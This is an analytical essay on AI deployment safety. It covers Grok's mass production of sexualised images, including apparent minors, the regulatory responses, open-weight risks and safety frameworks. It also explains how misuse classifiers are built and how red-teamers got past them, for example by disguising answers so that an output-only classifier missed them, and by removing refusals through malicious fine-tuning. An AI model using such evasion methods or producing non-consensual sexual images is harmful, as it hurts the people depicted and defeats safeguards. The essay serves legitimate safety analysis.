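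Several groups have estimated how many of the images were sexual. On 5 January, the European nonprofit AI Forensics published the earliest count, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the content was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

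The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted men and children too, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days. The different definitions explain much of the gap between the two totals. Musk has sued the Center, so neither side is neutral about the other, but a newspaper working separately also reached a figure in the millions.

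The estimate for children is much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. The figure estimates how many sexualised images appeared to show children. Courts decide which of those are illegal, so some later accounts are wrong to treat 23,000 as a minimum count of illegal images.

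The January restrictions were also incomplete. X used geo-blocking to apply the ban on revealing clothing only where the law prohibits such images, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that users of the separate app and website could continue to make sexual content in private. Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. The new limits did not remove images already posted, and on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample remained accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok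 generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Regulators moved fast at first. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January. On 16 January California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images. He gave the company five days to respond, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. Thirty-five state attorneys general then wrote to xAI, arguing that Grok's behaviour was "a feature, not a bug", as the law firm Kelley Drye reports in *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The European Commission opened an investigation later that month, and on 3 February French authorities searched X's Paris offices. *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) contrasts the search with the American government's restraint.

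Regulators' decisions have taken much longer. In October 2026 Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. It could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. xAI still restricted that service after talks with Ofcom, first for images of real people in revealing clothing and later for pornography. Regulators thus got safeguards from xAI through pressure and negotiation, months before any finding. The Commission's case was still open in December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

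Of the three cases, Grok's was the easiest to foresee. The consumer groups had described it in writing more than four months earlier. Rivals' products already had the safeguard, and xAI's own had it for the Spicy setting. X was also legally required to look for such risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced under EU law and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

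### How the reasons fit the cases

| | Bing Chat | ChatGPT and minors | Grok image editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 7 February 2023 | 30 November 2022 | December 2025, for everyone on X |
| Early warning | November 2022, user complaint | March 2023, Italian regulator | June 2025, widely seen post on X |
| Event that forced a change | Hostile conversations, mid-February 2023 | Lawsuit over a death, August 2025 | Millions of images, from late December 2025 |
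| Safeguard | Turn limits, 17 February 2023 | Parental controls, September 2025; age prediction, from January 2026 | Paying users only, 8 January 2026; limits on revealing images a week later |
| Available at release? | Yes, but not the right limit | Parental controls yes; age prediction probably not | Yes |

In each of these cases, the developer could have known what kind of harm to expect before the public release. But the cases are famous because they were scandals, so they don't refute the argument from hidden harms. When a developer notices an unexpected kind of spam and quietly blocks it, few people hear of it. Iterative deployment may work well for many small problems that nobody predicted, but it does little to justify leaving a predicted problem unaddressed.

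Real use helped developers most in adjusting safeguards, such as deciding where to cap a conversation or how to tell a teenager from an adult. A developer can usually start with a crude version of such a safeguard and refine it later. Microsoft did this with its turn limits, but introduced them only after problems had begun.

The argument about letting society adapt works best when the people at risk are the ones using the product. A Bing user who disliked the conversation could close the window, but the women whose photographs Grok altered had not chosen to take part, and early exposure could have taught them little that would have protected them. The length of the lag does not show this difference. Bing ran for ten days without a turn limit, about as long as the peak of the Grok episode, when Grok was posting around 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

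Competition clearly mattered to xAI. Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular, and Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. xAI was behind, and it loosened its safeguards to catch up with rivals that had kept stricter limits. This differs from the usual argument about competition, in which a careful developer has to drop its safeguards because careless rivals won't wait. If the looser product gains users and the company faces no penalty for a year, the next company that is behind may do the same.

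X's restriction must block some legitimate edits by harmless users, such as a swimwear shop's changes to its own catalogue, but this drawback is small. The objection is stronger for ChatGPT, because many adults want to discuss suicide for good reasons, including grief, research and fiction, and a blunt refusal could push away someone who needs help. Even there, the objection is about how the safeguard should work. It doesn't explain why parental controls took nearly three years to arrive, since they restrict only the accounts that families choose to link.

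### Why late repair fails for open weights

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI could repair their products because they ran them on their own servers. The case for learning after release is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer can apply the lessons only to its next model.

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022, along with code that passed each finished picture through a classifier and blacked out those it judged to be sexual. The classifier was a separate program running on the user's own machine, so users could leave it out, and many did. In November the company released version 2.0, which it had trained on data filtered to remove sexual images. Many users disliked the results, and Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later. Neither release changed the earlier copies, which people went on using and adapting.

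OpenAI, the leading advocate of iterative deployment, has accepted that the approach does not work for a release that can't be reversed. In July 2025, days before the planned launch of its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, Altman announced a delay for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It was the second delay that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Altman explained that nobody can pull weights back once they are out.

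Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could in biology and cybersecurity. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and OpenAI called the process malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to web browsing, and trained it to solve hacking exercises with software tools. They then compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability threshold, and of other developers' open-weight models.

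The altered model did worse than o3 in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with existing open-weight models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology and did not advance the state of the art in cybersecurity. On that basis, OpenAI released the original model in two sizes, as gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025.

This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses dangerous requests, since refusal is the first thing an attacker would train away. OpenAI also knew the model and had plenty of computing power, so it probably tried harder than most attackers could. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the results hold only for the methods of mid-2025, while the weights will still be available when better methods exist. The test also compares the model with other open models, so if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each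 can pass while the total risk keeps rising.

Tests of this kind help a developer decide whether to publish a model, but they don't make it safer. The most promising method so far for doing that is data filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues tried with biology. They trained some models on about 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text and others on a filtered version, then compared both with models that had received protective training afterwards. They tested the models' knowledge of weapons-related biology with multiple-choice questions. They removed questions that a model could get right from patterns in the answer options, and added a version in which the model had to complete a statement without being given any options. The filtered models scored close to chance.

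The filtered models withstood retraining attacks that used up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, probably because an attacker has to teach a filtered model from the beginning instead of merely undoing its refusals. Open-weight developers need a safeguard like this, which remains in place when someone else controls the copy.

But 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the text used to train the models, so an attacker still needs far less computing power than the developer did. Finding the right text and knowing that it's right may be harder, though this is less of an obstacle for a state laboratory than for an amateur. To stop the filtered models from using dangerous information supplied with a request, the researchers added circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it turns to a harmful topic. This helped when an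 attacker only supplied documents, but none of the combinations they tested withstood an attacker who retrained the model first and then supplied the documents.

Filtering may also not work for every model or every danger. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering suits dangers that depend on a narrow body of specialist knowledge, and computer hacking is much harder to filter out. A model that writes and corrects software well already has many of the skills needed to find flaws in it, and a developer could not remove those skills without ruining the product. For such skills, an open-weight developer has no equally durable safeguard to add before or after release, so its main decision is whether to publish the model at all.

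## How do developers make a release wait for its safeguards?

Even a hosted model can do serious harm before its developer fixes it, so the largest developers have written down in advance when they must delay a release until safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first of these frontier safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026) count eleven other companies that have since published their own.

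The frameworks share a rule that if a model reaches a capability threshold, certain safeguards must be working before the company goes further with it. Companies write the rule early because it is easier to promise a delay before anyone knows which product will be delayed or how much the delay will cost.

### The rule step by step

The developer first defines a capability threshold. One example, from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

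It then tests the model for that ability. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use stand-ins, such as questions and laboratory planning tasks that resemble single steps of the work. Anthropic also ran "uplift" trials, which measure how much better novices do with the model than with a search engine or an older model. Biosecurity experts graded the results.

Next, the company interprets the test results, which often don't put the model clearly above or below the threshold. Since a revision in October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold, so the burden of proof lay with whoever wanted to release it. Brundage feared that OpenAI's account of iterative deployment put the burden on those who wanted to hold a model back.

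If the model has crossed the threshold, or the developer can't show that it hasn't, the developer must show that its safeguards are good enough. The developer tests the safeguards by attacking them and has outsiders do the same. It then writes a structured argument, called a "safety case", for why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the argument fails, the developer delays the release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as measuring both the danger and the safeguards, and requiring the safeguards to meet a minimum once the danger passes a set limit. In practice, that minimum is often vague. The critic ailabwatch complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

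### What has to be ready, and when

Anthropic's firmest promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, continual attacks by testers and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic promises less for more dangerous abilities, as explained below.

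OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds: "High" is an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" is one that could open up unprecedented new routes. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but the company's leaders make the final decision. By November 2026 OpenAI had added checks between stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users.

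Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company reviews a safety case before any external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level. In September 2025, the company extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

| Stage | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, 2025 framework and November 2026 practice | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
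|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Goals for monitoring and security; promises to halt only in limited circumstances | Safeguards at Critical; no live internet access for frontier training | Routine mitigations before a model reaches a threshold |
| Use inside the company | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model adds significant risk | Safety review | Safety case for large-scale use, at the AI-research thresholds |
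| Release to outsiders | ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons; published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Safeguards at High; safety review | Safety case once a model reaches a relevant threshold |

As written, OpenAI's rule now applies earliest and covers the most stages. Anthropic's 30-day period starts when the company makes its finding about an internal model, so employees may be using that model before the analysis appears. All three companies judge whether their own models have passed.

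### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its ordinary protections, ASL-2, because the model was well below the weapons threshold. But the model had improved somewhat on the stand-in tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After the launch, the company decided to apply the stronger ASL-3 protections to its next and most advanced model, even if it had not yet found that the model needed them.

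Anthropic said it wanted to be able to apply the protections before they might be required, and that it wanted to start early because it expected to have to revise them repeatedly. The second reason resembles OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, but Anthropic began testing its protections before it released a model that needed them. It put the new classifiers in front of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not dangerous enough to require them, and offered outside researchers rewards for getting past them.

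Anthropic began work on its ASL-3 safeguards earlier than this account suggests. By October 2024, four months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, it had published a plan for them and said that its teams were building them. Anthropic decided when to use the safeguards based on the warning from that model, but it could hardly have had them ready in time if it had started building them then.

Claude Opus 4 launched on 22 May 2025. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic still had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that in such a case "we want to bias towards caution". Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections at launch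 and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that they were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, had improved less and kept the ASL-2 protections.

At first, Anthropic's classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also names chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The security measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups, and Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to attacks by states. Eight days before the launch, it had also revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. That is a reasonable argument about weapons, but the standard only partly binds Anthropic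 if the company can change it a week before having to meet it.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. In June 2025 it had warned that it expected coming models to reach its High threshold in biology, meaning that they could help a novice cause severe biological harm. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for a user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the biology threshold, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The agent's safeguards were running on launch day, as a High rating requires.

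Both companies thus acted as if their model had crossed the line, though they weren't certain it had, and both had safeguards in place by the time it was released. Nobody outside the companies can say whether these precautions were necessary. More importantly, neither case shows what a company does when its tests can't rule out a danger and its safeguards aren't finished.

According to TIME, Anthropic thinks the safeguards were finished because a rule against releasing a model without them gives a company a commercial reason to start early. If the company builds them late, it will lose customers. This seems to me the best argument for such rules, but it depends on the company believing that it really would wait.

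### Why the warning has to come before the threshold

Developers test models only occasionally, and safeguards take months to build. If the warning came only when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, a model could pass one test just below that level and be far above it by the next. Frameworks therefore need a buffer between the level that triggers the warning and the level that is dangerous.

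Anthropic's first policy called for new tests whenever effective compute, the computing power used for training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. To leave a buffer, the tests were supposed to give warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. In the worst case, a model would be just under that warning level at one test and at about 67% of the dangerous level at the next. Effective compute could then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the safeguards were needed. With no buffer, the model could be at almost four times the dangerous level by the second test.

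The time this allows depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute hypothetically doubled every six months, it would take about three and a half months to grow by a factor of 1.5. The policy also called for tests every three months, which at that rate would leave at least a year. The 2024 revision lengthened that interval to six months, which would leave about nine and a half months.

The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have understated its abilities. Anthropic replaced the buffer with an informal estimate of how further progress would affect the results. This is more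 honest than giving a precise number nobody can measure, but outsiders can no longer check whether the gap is wide enough.

A buffer can work without such precision. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google as saying that it had accelerated its mitigation work because a revision in the next few months might reach that level. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some fields to catch less extreme risks sooner.

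### When tests cannot rule a danger out

Treating "we can't rule it out" as "yes" makes sense when the safeguard's burden is small compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose a model has probability *p* of being past the threshold, the safeguard would prevent expected harm *H* if it is, and using the safeguard imposes a burden *C*. The safeguard is worth using when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is a thousand times *C*, a probability above 0.1% is enough. For Claude Opus 4, the burden was some extra computing and some blocked requests from harmless users, so Anthropic did not need to be at all sure that the model was dangerous.

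The calculation changes when no adequate safeguard exists and the only precaution is to stop. *C* is then the cost of a pause of unknown length, which gives a company a strong motive to conclude that its model is below the threshold.

Anthropic came close to this problem with its threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the argument it would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy replaced the threshold with a far higher one, which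 a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic has since revised the definition and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Clauses about competitors

Most of the pressure to relax the rule comes from rivals. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's release. The company said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

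Anthropic had an escape clause from the start and later widened it. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the clause applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

These clauses make some sense for misuse. If anyone can get the same help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a strict filter on Claude or ChatGPT mostly inconveniences honest users. But the argument holds only where the rival's model is as capable and as easy to reach. It is much weaker for accidents inside the company, because running an unreliable agent there is no safer when a rival is careless too. Stelling and colleagues add that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors,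 which could lower standards across the industry. Under such a measure, each company can truthfully say that it adds little to the danger the others have created.

Stelling and colleagues, then at the nonprofit SaferAI, also graded how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would reach 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause.

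The grades measure written commitments, so a company could score well and then break them. They also involve a good deal of judgment, and SaferAI's own staff helped develop the scheme behind the criteria. Still, the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. They graded the companies before Anthropic, the top scorer, rewrote its policy.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

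Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, removed that pledge. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but it turned the stronger ones it had planned for later models, such as security able to withstand theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

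Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can automate the work of top research teams, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. Neither covers a close race with a careless competitor, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the most likely situation.

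The company's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If the careful ones stopped, they would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund report another reason, that the old rule discouraged honesty. Crossing a threshold could trigger very costly measures or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the highest level of security was not currently possible.

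In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of dated safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but the company grades its progress in public. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways round its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its paid outside testers together. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early.

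According to thezvi, the most important thing missing is a check that a model must pass before release. Anthropic now has to make a "strong argument" for safety, but it also decides what counts as strong, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if enough money depends on it. He would accept flexible wording if someone trustworthy judged the argument, though he grants that letting a government block releases has its own dangers.

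Williams and Freund share part of this worry. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also point out that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and the escape clause had already made the pledge conditional. Keeping the pledge and then invoking the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each new model added little risk. On balance, they prefer an open admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

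That reply is persuasive about honesty, but it overlooks how the old pledge put pressure on staff. Even before anyone had to keep the pledge, the threat of a delay pushed them to finish the ASL-3 protections in time for Claude Opus 4. Missing a roadmap goal causes the company some embarrassment but doesn't cost it revenue, as missing a launch does. The October result shows that staff can also finish work on time when the goal has a date, though one success that the company graded itself is thin evidence.

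### Pauses without a pledge

Later in 2026 both companies held models back. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It now requires monitoring of training runs and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. By then it suspected Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

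On 30 November Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safeguards could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may be used in research on their successors. The announcement came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly. Critics of version 3.0 had wrongly feared, in this case, that Anthropic would no longer even consider a pause. But the company decides when to pause and resume releases, and its policy did not require it to do either.

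In the same essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards requiring every company to prove its safeguards adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce these standards. They would also need a threshold that everyone measures in the same way. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because the figures come from the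 company's internal code.

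## How long does a misuse classifier take to build and test, and how well does it work on release day?

Anthropic took at least seven months to go from a published plan for its first weapons classifiers to launching them with Claude Opus 4. A classifier for nuclear weapons followed a year of testing by government specialists. Developers can reuse much of this work for later models. They rarely publish how long each step took. On release day, a well-tested classifier flags few harmless requests and stops most known attacks, but expert testers have got past the safeguards of leading models, in one case after six hours' work.

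### From a written policy to a working classifier

Building a misuse classifier starts with a written policy on what to block. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are and aren't allowed. Developers can draft this policy before the model exists, because the difference between a chemistry lesson and instructions for a weapon doesn't depend on which model gives the answer.

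Next, the developer needs examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how people collect and label thousands of safe and unsafe passages for a traditional classifier, which learns to tell them apart without seeing the policy. Anthropic uses synthetic examples, which a language model writes from the constitution. This is faster and supplies many examples of requests that are rare in real life.

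The developer then trains the classifier on the examples. If the classifier is a separate small model, the developer can do this early too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to protect the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer can't train probes until the model they will monitor exists. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains and tunes probes separately for each model.

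A trained classifier gives each conversation a score, and the service blocks conversations that reach a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. In tests, Anthropic's researchers usually set the threshold so that a classifier would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Old conversations are good enough for setting a first threshold, but people may use a new model differently.

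Testers then attack the classifier, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. Before letting the classifier block conversations, the developer can run it in "shadow" mode, in which it only labels real ones. The developer continues to make fixes after launch.

| Step | Can it start before the model exists? | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | Yes | Changes prompted by new abilities or real use |
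| Generate and label examples | Yes | Examples from the new model's traffic |
| Train a separate classifier | Yes | Little |
| Train a probe | No | Everything, until the model is nearly finished |
| Set the blocking level | Provisionally, on old conversations | The final setting, which needs real traffic |
| Attack the classifier | Partly, on an older model | Tests of the model and its safeguards together |
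| Switch it on | In shadow mode, on an older model | Blocking on the new model |
| Repair it | Yes, for flaws found in early tests | Repairs for attacks nobody has invented yet |

Developers therefore have to build the probe, set the blocking level and test the complete system against attacks between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its classifiers and other protections.

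### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked the user's request with one classifier and the model's answer with another. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited their practical use. Later testing showed that attackers could disguise an answer to look harmless on its own, because the second classifier saw answers without the questions.

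Attacks that relied on disguise made the model less useful to attackers. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of the questions right on a test of graduate-level science, but only 32% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attack scores is a bad sign, because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, closed the gap with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. This took 50% more computing than the 2025 design. To reduce the computing needed, they added a lighter first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check, because each one only leads to a second check.

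Suppose that running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. A lighter classifier that needs a third as much takes 0.33 units, and if it passes 10% of conversations on to the larger one, the total is 0.43. A probe takes almost no compute, and the one in the final system passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, or about an eighth of the total with the lighter classifier.

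The probe needs little computation because it reuses numbers the protected model has already computed. For each token, it multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score, *z*. The researchers estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

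Two changes to the training made the probe more reliable. The researchers averaged *z* over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag. They also weighted each position in a conversation by *e* to the power of its averaged score, so that errors count most where the score is highest. A harmful and a harmless conversation may begin with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm for both openings. With the new weights, a position with a score of 4 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can then give the opening a low score and still flag the harmful part when it begins.

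For a suspicious conversation, the final system combines 55% of the probe's score with 45% of the larger classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

The researchers asked paid testers to find a single method of making the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

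| System | Computing cost, compared with the 2025 design | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, or a little over four weeks of full-time work for ten people. They found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours. None of their methods got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

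This is a strong result, but luck could have played a large part. If the final system had been no better than the 2025 design, testers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. This estimate assumes equally skilled testers and equally hard questions, but the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers define one as a method that works on a majority of the questions, and the weakness that testers found would meet that definition.

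The testers in the bounty programme may not have been the strongest attackers either. They found no method that worked on all eight questions against the version with two separate classifiers, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic reports a 40-fold saving over the exchange classifier alone. Compared with the cheaper 2025 design, the saving is about 29-fold. If that design's 23% overhead is the right starting point, the new system adds a little under 1% to the cost of running the model, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave it out.

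The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks, because the researchers compare the new 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, even though their own later version of the 2025 design flagged only 0.073%. The final system also flagged slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

At a million requests a day, a 0.05% flag rate means 500 flagged requests, compared with 3,800 at the original rate. The 0.05% rate comes from a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the new system did not block anyone. It includes correct flags as well as mistakes. In the invented service used earlier, 1 request in 100,000 was harmful and the classifier caught 90% of those. At those rates, about 9 of the 500 flags would be correct and 491 would be on harmless requests.

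A rate of 0.05% would mean refusing about 1 harmless request in 2,000. The refusals would be unevenly spread, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biologist might be refused every week, while most users would never notice a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 had already been public for two months when the shadow run began, so the 0.05% describes an upgrade to a released model rather than performance on release day.

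### The nuclear classifier

Some policies require knowledge that a company isn't allowed to have. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic worked with US national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed the company to use it.

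Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It generated hundreds of artificial test prompts because it could not share users' conversations and the NNSA could not share secrets. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the expected ones, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the test. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

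Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, and these made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). The test was therefore very different from ordinary use, where conversations about nuclear weapons of any kind are rare. It also included few harmless prompts. If there were 300 prompts in total, for example, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would have about a 45% chance of getting all 80 right.

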